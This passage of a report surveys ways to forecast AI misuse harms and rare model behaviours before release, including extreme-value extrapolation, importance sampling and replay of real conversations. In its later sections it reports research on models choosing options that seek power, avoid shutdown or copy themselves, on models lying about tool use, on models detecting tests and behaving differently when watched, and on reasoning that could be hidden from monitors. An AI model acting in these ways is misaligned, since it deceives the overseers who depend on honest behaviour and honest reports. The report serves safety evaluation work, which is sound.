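The ranges in the table are invented, but real experts seem to have similar trouble. Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor for one kind of attack (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. This could be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

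### The 2025 study of biological risk

Forecasters can also skip the chain and estimate the final risk directly under different assumptions about AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some capability.

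The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts forecast similar increases for some other capabilities, and the generalists' answers were close to the experts'.

If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and companies that make synthetic DNA were required to screen customers and orders. Based on the medians, these safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). That estimate assumes the measures are in place and gives little indication of how likely governments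 and companies are to adopt them.

The experts were well qualified to judge the biology. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They were much less successful at predicting AI, and most thought no model would match the top virology team until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the risk estimates prompted the researchers to test existing models, and they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the team by April 2025. The researchers thought models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

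### Whether 1.5% is now the risk

It is tempting to conclude that, since the condition is met, the experts' estimate of the current risk is 1.5%. The numbers seem to support this. A baseline has to be an average of the forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely the condition is. If the risk without the condition was 0.2%, a baseline of 0.3% implies that the experts gave the condition only about an 8% chance:

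0.08 × 1.5% + 0.92 × 0.2% ≈ 0.3%

On this view, the experts' baseline was low mainly because they thought such a test result was years away, and they should have raised their estimate to 1.5% when they learned that they were wrong.

But a conditional forecast also includes whatever else the forecaster infers from the condition. Someone who expects a result after 2030 and is told to imagine it in early 2026 may picture a world in which AI has advanced quickly at everything, including guiding a beginner through laboratory work. In reality, one model met the condition more narrowly, by doing well on a set of questions. In a later trial, novices with language models were no better at laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The relevant probability is now the risk given the test result and everything learned since, which nobody in the original study estimated.

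The exact wording is a smaller problem. A memo on the study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, specifies results "achieved in the first quarter of 2026", and o3 was tested almost a year earlier. The gap should make little difference, since newer models can presumably do what o3 did.

A later survey gives more direct evidence against the 1.5% figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They began work on the survey after August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. The median answer was still 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the result of the novice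 trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

These were different people answering a slightly broader question, and some may not have known about o3's result. Even so, the survey makes it hard to present 1.5% as what experts now believe. New trial results might move their estimates back toward that number. If a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

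The original study is still useful because its conditional forecasts separate when the capability would arrive from how dangerous it would be. Participants misjudged the timing, but that doesn't show that they misjudged the danger. A policymaker who saw only the 0.3% forecast would have had no hint that its accuracy depended on a test someone could run that spring.

### GovAI's conversion model

Researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, have built a model that calculates biological risk from the chain instead of asking for it directly. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups, so states and laboratory accidents are excluded. The model multiplies six factors:

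- how many people have the education and money to attempt an attack
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI passed two tests. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI increases the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points. In the other, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The table gives the estimates before any new safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

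| | Baseline | AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People with the necessary ability | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training and Righetti assumes that less trained people are less likely to try. This assumption partly offsets another, that some people become more willing to try once AI improves their chances.

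The ranges for the yearly risk overlap from 0.15% to 1.4%. Righetti attributes the wide baseline ranges to uncertainty about how many trained biologists would want to cause an epidemic and about the worst epidemics. As in the fraud example, the number of attackers and the harm from each successful attack matter most, and a laboratory trial would measure neither.

The figure of 2,000 deaths is the median of many simulations, and most of the risk comes from the highest simulated values. If the values follow a lognormal distribution with the range in the table, their mean is about 9,000 deaths a year. The mean is more relevant for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it would save. Both figures are averages over many years with no such deaths and a few with very many.

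Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, which he equates with OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their own median estimates were lower, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates provide only limited confirmation because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis. Agreement with the 2025 survey is also weak evidence, because Righetti helped run it and used its answers to set some of the model's inputs.

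The model has two versions with different estimates, so it matters which one is cited. A shorter summary under the same title, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage. The summary appears to be older, because GovAI's list of reports, *Threat Modeling*, dates this one to December 2025 and gives an abstract that matches the longer version. The summary's yearly risk figures happen to equal the reviewers' medians in the longer version, so the two sets of figures are easy to confuse.

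### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide real data for some parts of the chain. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack, starting with estimates of yearly damage without AI. They linked the factors in each model to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each factor, an estimator was told the hardest benchmark task an AI system could complete and gave a range for how attackers with access to that system would do. A computer then drew values from these ranges thousands of times, multiplying them each time, to get a distribution of yearly losses.

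The nine human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one real expert checked for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

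In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues say the numbers are illustrative and should not be read as forecasts. That caution seems right, because the language model sometimes predicted less danger from a system that could do harder tasks, and one human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline. The scenario models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. Two experts whose estimates of total damage differ tenfold can find out whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about what AI can do for them.

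GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from July 2026, forecasts damage from malicious programs that spread between computers on their own and destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of at least one such attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to supply the hardest component was widely available. Under the same assumption, expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, but past worms provide a record of damage. Another GovAI report, on power grids, has less historical evidence to draw on, because the blackout it considers would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any caused by a cyberattack.

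### Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI

When misuse is frequent, forecasters can predict a published total, such as cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion for 2025. The table shows the median expert's forecasts for 2026 and 2028 alongside the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2031.

| AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
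| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 would reach $93 billion or more. Many respondents expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to drive the increase. Those who forecast high losses thought AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Both medians are lower than a simple extrapolation would give. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022, when they were $10.3 billion, to 2025. Six more years at that rate would bring them to about $87 billion. The medians imply growth of 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress, so experts expected the growth in losses to slow in both cases.

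The forecasts for 2026 are also odd because the two scenarios differ by $6 billion, even though more than a third of the year had passed when the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June. Progress later in the decade cannot affect losses in 2026. Experts may have reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have more capable AI. The same kind of inference complicates the 1.5% biorisk figure.

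The $24 billion gap in 2031 is the difference between the scenarios with faster and slower AI progress. It doesn't measure all the damage due to AI, because criminals use AI in both scenarios. The FBI's total can't isolate AI's share either, because many other things affect it. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes how criminals who sell hacking tools and services have opened cybercrime to people with little technical skill. That trend would raise losses even if AI stopped improving. The total also depends on how much of people's money is online and how many victims file complaints, and banks lower it by using AI to stop fraud.

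Complaints to the FBI that mention AI are an incomplete measure of AI-enabled crime, because they depend on victims recognising that AI was used. They made up about 2% of the more than one million complaints in 2025 and 4% of the losses. Fortra's *AI and Cryptocurrency Scams Are Costing Americans Billions, FBI Reports* notes that the FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI-enabled crime, so there are no earlier figures to compare with these.

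A worldwide estimate would not reveal AI's contribution either. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and used victim surveys and security spending data to produce their own. They put the cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase due to AI would add $100 billion, enough to reach some AI companies' thresholds for extra safeguards, but too little to detect when the range is nine times as wide. About a fifth of the total is spending on defence, which could rise because companies fear AI, even if crime does not increase.

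Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that AI-driven increases can't be detected directly in such data. They suggest looking for AI-generated code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in who fraud operations hire. These would show whether criminals are adopting AI, but a forecaster would still need to estimate how much more they steal as a result.

### Developers' threat reports as data

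AI developers can observe some misuse directly by monitoring their services. They ban accounts and publish threat reports on what they find. Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report among their examples of AI giving attackers meaningful help. One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse happens, but threat reports are much less reliable for estimating how often it happens.

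Each developer sees only its own customers, so attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't appear in any developer's reports. Careful attackers are also harder to catch than careless ones, so the published cases may make misuse look clumsier than it is. Developers choose which cases to describe, and they may prefer those they stopped early or those that are new and interesting, and leave out many routine scams. The number of banned accounts is a poor estimate of the number of attackers, since one person can open several accounts.

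Developers also rarely learn how an attack ended. Their records may show that someone asked for help with a fraudulent message, but not whether a victim paid. Threat reports can therefore help estimate the first two factors in the chain, attackers and attempts, but provide little evidence about success or harm.

Developers could better estimate the number of attempts by sampling. Suppose a company has 10 million conversations and its software flags 10,000 as suspicious. Reviewers check a random 500 of the flagged conversations and find 100 attempted crimes, which implies about 2,000 among all those flagged. They also check a random 50,000 of the rest and find one. Each conversation in this second sample represents about 200, so the estimate for the unflagged group is 200, with a 95% range from about 5 to 1,100. The estimated total is about 2,200. If the company made its software stricter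 the next year, a count of banned accounts would probably go up, but the expected total would stay the same because some crimes would just move from the unflagged group to the flagged one.

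## Predicting a model's rare behaviours before deployment

Developers can sample real conversations only after people start using a model, so before release they have to rely on tests. A typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions. If a model behaves well on all of 1,000 randomly chosen queries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 3 million failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at this scale.

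In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close each query came to producing a failure, then used the closest ones to forecast what would happen with many more queries. This gives forecasters something to extrapolate from even when every query in a test passes.

### Elicitation probability and three risk quantities

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows a specified behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, and a test that samples one answer will almost always record a refusal.

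Small probabilities of harmful answers are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

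Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that a model receives in use.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers each query once.

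If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, the aggregate risk is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose a model receives 1,000 queries, one with an elicitation probability of 20% and 999 with 0.05%. The worst-query risk is 20%, and the behaviour frequency for a threshold of 10% is 1 in 1,000. The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9995⁹⁹⁹, or about 51%. If the developer blocks the worst query, the aggregate risk falls only to 39%, because the other 999 small probabilities add up.

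### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The method starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of every test query and converting it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher probability. The conversion spreads out tiny probabilities, which would otherwise all look like zero. It also keeps every forecast below 1, since any score converts back to a probability below 1.

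The next step uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a simple pattern once ψ is high enough:

ln S ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They have no proof that elicitation scores must follow it, but they argue for it by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then check whether it works.

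To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Since a is negative, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by a fixed amount and shrinks −ln p by a fixed factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Extending the pattern gives the last two rows of the table.

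| Number of queries | −ln p | Score ψ | Probability that one query in this number exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is therefore about 13%, although no test query came near that. Extending the line until p reaches 50% gives a behaviour frequency of about one query in 47 million. To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary queries from the test results and the rarest ones from the line.

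The top 0.1% of 1,000 queries is a single query, so the forecast is sensitive to chance. If that query's probability had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 4%, and if it had been 2%, the forecast would be 29%. Fitting a line to ten scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base models of both. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, the behaviour they forecast was one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate the probability of a fixed text without sampling.

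They compared the method with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast of extreme scores depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
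| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Misses this large are possible because the probability of one exact text can be extremely small.

The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the extreme-value method tended to overestimate the risk somewhat, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

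In a smaller test that was closer to what developers care about, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per topic and counted any answer that contained a keyword for the dangerous information. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer for any deployment query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3. When no test query had reached a probability of 50% but a deployment query did, the method had predicted that one would 75% of the time.

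Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and adds noise. With 100 answers per query, a query whose true elicitation probability is 0.1% will produce no failures about 90% of the time. The highest measured values also tend to be too high. If 1,000 queries all had a true probability of 1%, the highest measured value with 100 answers each would typically be 5% or 6%, and a line fitted to the top ten would extrapolate a trend caused by chance alone.

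The researchers also tested the method on misaligned choices by ordinary assistants. They generated about 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the test has pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors rose to 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

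All of these models date from 2024, and the largest extrapolation was to 900 times as many queries as in the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Under-prediction on real prompts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on eleven newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would start with an offensive word. The method under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the other 2,050.

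They trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance in the test sample, which usually makes forecasts slightly too high. The second is a curved tail, which makes the forecast too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the straight line assumes. The third is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test but appears in deployment. For example, a test of 1,000 ordinary questions may contain no skilled attempts to trick the model, and the scores on those questions may not help predict how the model responds to such attempts.

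This probably explains why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates. A language model wrote all their queries on a topic from one set of instructions, so the test and deployment queries were very similar. Real prompts vary more, so the WildChat result is the better guide to how well the method would work in practice.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment. On new sets of toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this training that changes the model very little cut the squared error to about a third. Training against a score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. In an experiment with a secret password, the score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064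 longer replies from each trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

### Estimating low probabilities directly

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem called *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the chance that a model produces a specified output on a random input, given an exact description of how inputs are generated, even when that chance is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. The model always gives its most likely next word, so all the randomness comes from the input.

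One approach is *importance sampling*, which samples from a distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose one kind of input makes up a millionth of all inputs and always causes a failure. If an analyst raises its share to a half, about 500 of 1,000 samples will fail. Failures are 500,000 times as common as they should be, so each counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 500 × (1/500,000) / 1,000, which is the correct one in a million.

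Another approach, *activation extrapolation*, estimates how often a model will produce a rare output without needing to find an example of it. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often those values would reach the region that produces the rare output.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with more than four billion samples. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that causes the behaviour, so Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't require such an input. Their models had at most four layers, and each behaviour was a single word or word fragment.

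Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers of full chat models. They altered a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled harmful answers from the altered version, and reweighted them to match the original model's probabilities. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

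They then used these estimates to forecast worst-query risk, with good results, but the test was easy. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, putting 30% in an evaluation set and 70% in a deployment set. This made the test easy because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and most requests would have had rewordings in both.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and answers, so their method works on closed models. They run a batch of prompts, keep a fixed share of them, those with the most extreme answers, generate variations of those prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. If they keep a tenth each time and reach the target behaviour after three rounds, its probability is about 0.1³, or one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations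 to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses prompts generated by a mathematical procedure rather than written by users, and it warns against reading its results as rates in real use. More accurate estimates for individual queries could still improve deployment forecasts, and the paper suggests feeding its own estimates into the extreme-value method.

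### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test a new one on real conversations instead of invented queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies with a given misbehaviour as the forecast of its rate after release.

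The researchers compared forecast and observed rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across 60 pairs, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. It was this high partly because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others in every model. A harder test is to compare the forecasts with a rule that predicts no change from the previous model. The table shows the two categories in which the forecast for GPT-5.4 beat this rule by the most and the two in which it lost by the most, in cases per 100,000 replies.

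| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 23 | 18 | 45 |
| Stating made-up facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35 | 11 |

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

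Replay beat the no-change rule in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the rule in eight. That comparison favours replay because it includes only categories in which the no-change rule was certain to be wrong, and a developer can't identify those before release. Replay had a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. Among 13 large changes in disallowed content across the three launches, replay predicted the direction of 12 and the usual tests predicted seven.

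Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release and revised them after it, but before looking at the observed rates. After seeing those rates, they found errors in both comparison forecasts. Correcting the errors made replay look worse, and they reported the corrected results.

To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the users were the same, any gap between the rates in the replays and the observed rates must have come from the simulation. Most of the large errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they say they have since fixed.

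Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to measure, whereas the extreme-value method requires researchers to choose a behaviour to score. Williams and colleagues say an automated review of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But replay can easily miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

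### Changed use and adaptive users

All these forecasts depend on future queries resembling those in the test. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test queries used only the mildest kind of trick and the deployment queries used the others. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, the worst cases from two sets of queries can differ by any amount even when the sets are almost identical by standard measures.

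In the GPT-5.4 replay, changes in how people used the product mattered less than flaws in the simulation. But the conversations came from the same product a few months earlier, and only from people who let OpenAI use their data. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts and chats with file attachments. Replaying old conversations can't show how a model will behave with a tool that didn't exist at the time.

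*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether outsiders could make such forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is useful to a regulator with no access to private conversations, but too low to settle a close comparison.

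Jones and colleagues assume that people draw their queries from a fixed distribution, but someone who gets a refusal can reword the request. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most effective wording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

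People can also repeat and share queries that work. A user who found the query with a 13% elicitation probability in the worked example would have about a 50% chance of eliciting the behaviour within five tries. If the user posted the query online, it could go from one in 100,000 queries to common within days. The forecast would then be wrong even if its estimate of that query's risk was correct.

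### Long agent tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, each depending on files, websites and the results of earlier actions. If each of 300 steps had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one during the task would be about 3%. In practice one mistake can lead to others, so the steps aren't independent, and this calculation can't reliably turn a failure rate from tests of single replies into a rate for whole tasks.

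Agent tasks are also hard to replay, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast, and the developer often cannot rebuild those systems as they were. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the results of the agent's actions. The second model could consult the original task record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only network services.

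The test used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Fooling a judge is weaker evidence than a correct forecast. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates when replaying its own tasks and in real use, but that comparison did not involve a new model. Williams and colleagues give forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no observed rates to compare them with. Their sample included only tasks with a complete record of the code, which may be easier to simulate than work that depends on other people or changing websites.

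### Errors by the automatic grader

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so these methods use software to detect misbehaviour. False alarms can far outnumber the real cases, as they can when software resolves questions about rare disasters, and they can also hide a trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of every 100,000 replies, and the software catches 90% of those cases but also wrongly flags 10 harmless replies. The reported rate will be 11.8 per 100,000. If the next model misbehaves twice as often, the reported rate will rise to only 13.6, an increase of 15%.

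Comparing forecasts with observed rates doesn't expose this error if the same grader produces both. In the example, the developer could predict a rate of 11.8 from a replay and observe 11.8 after release, although the true rate was 2. The OpenAI comparison has this limitation because the researchers used the same graders before and after release. They had validated the graders earlier but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

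Extreme-value forecasts are especially vulnerable to grading errors because they use only the ten highest scores. If the grader marks a harmless answer as harmful, the query behind it can end up in the top ten and tilt the fitted line. Missed harmful answers also distort the forecast. Jones and colleagues' keyword check would overlook a dangerous answer that avoided the keyword, and Angell and colleagues note that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that its judge doesn't recognise.

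### Models that detect tests

A forecast will be too low if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations but recognises 99% of test queries and behaves perfectly on those. The test will show a rate of 1 in 100,000, one hundredth of the real rate. Adding more queries of the same kind would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

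Williams and colleagues measured in several ways whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also had monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs that it believed it was in a safety test or was considering how someone would check or score its work.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about checks or scoring |
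|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily think of it unprompted or act differently. But the monitors judged that thoughts about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the safety tests than in replayed conversations, so such thoughts could still make forecasts less accurate.

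Replay greatly reduces this source of error because the conversations come from real users. Even with similar averages, a model could still recognise the test in the few conversations that matter most, such as those in which it could do serious damage with its tools. The monitors can read only what the model writes down. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out important steps of their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions, and a monitor would then miss a model that had recognised the test.

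## Forecasting evaluation results and declared risk levels

Before a developer releases a model, outsiders can try to forecast its score on a fixed set of tasks, such as Cybench. They can also try to forecast the result of an experiment in which people attempt something with and without AI, such as the laboratory trial with novices, or the risk level that the developer will declare. A score depends on the model and the rules for running the test. An experiment's result also depends on the people who take part, and a declared risk level also depends on what the developer decides when the evidence is unclear.

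### Test scores in the 2025 survey

The best-documented forecasts of evaluation scores and declared risk levels come from AI Digest's survey for 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

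| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
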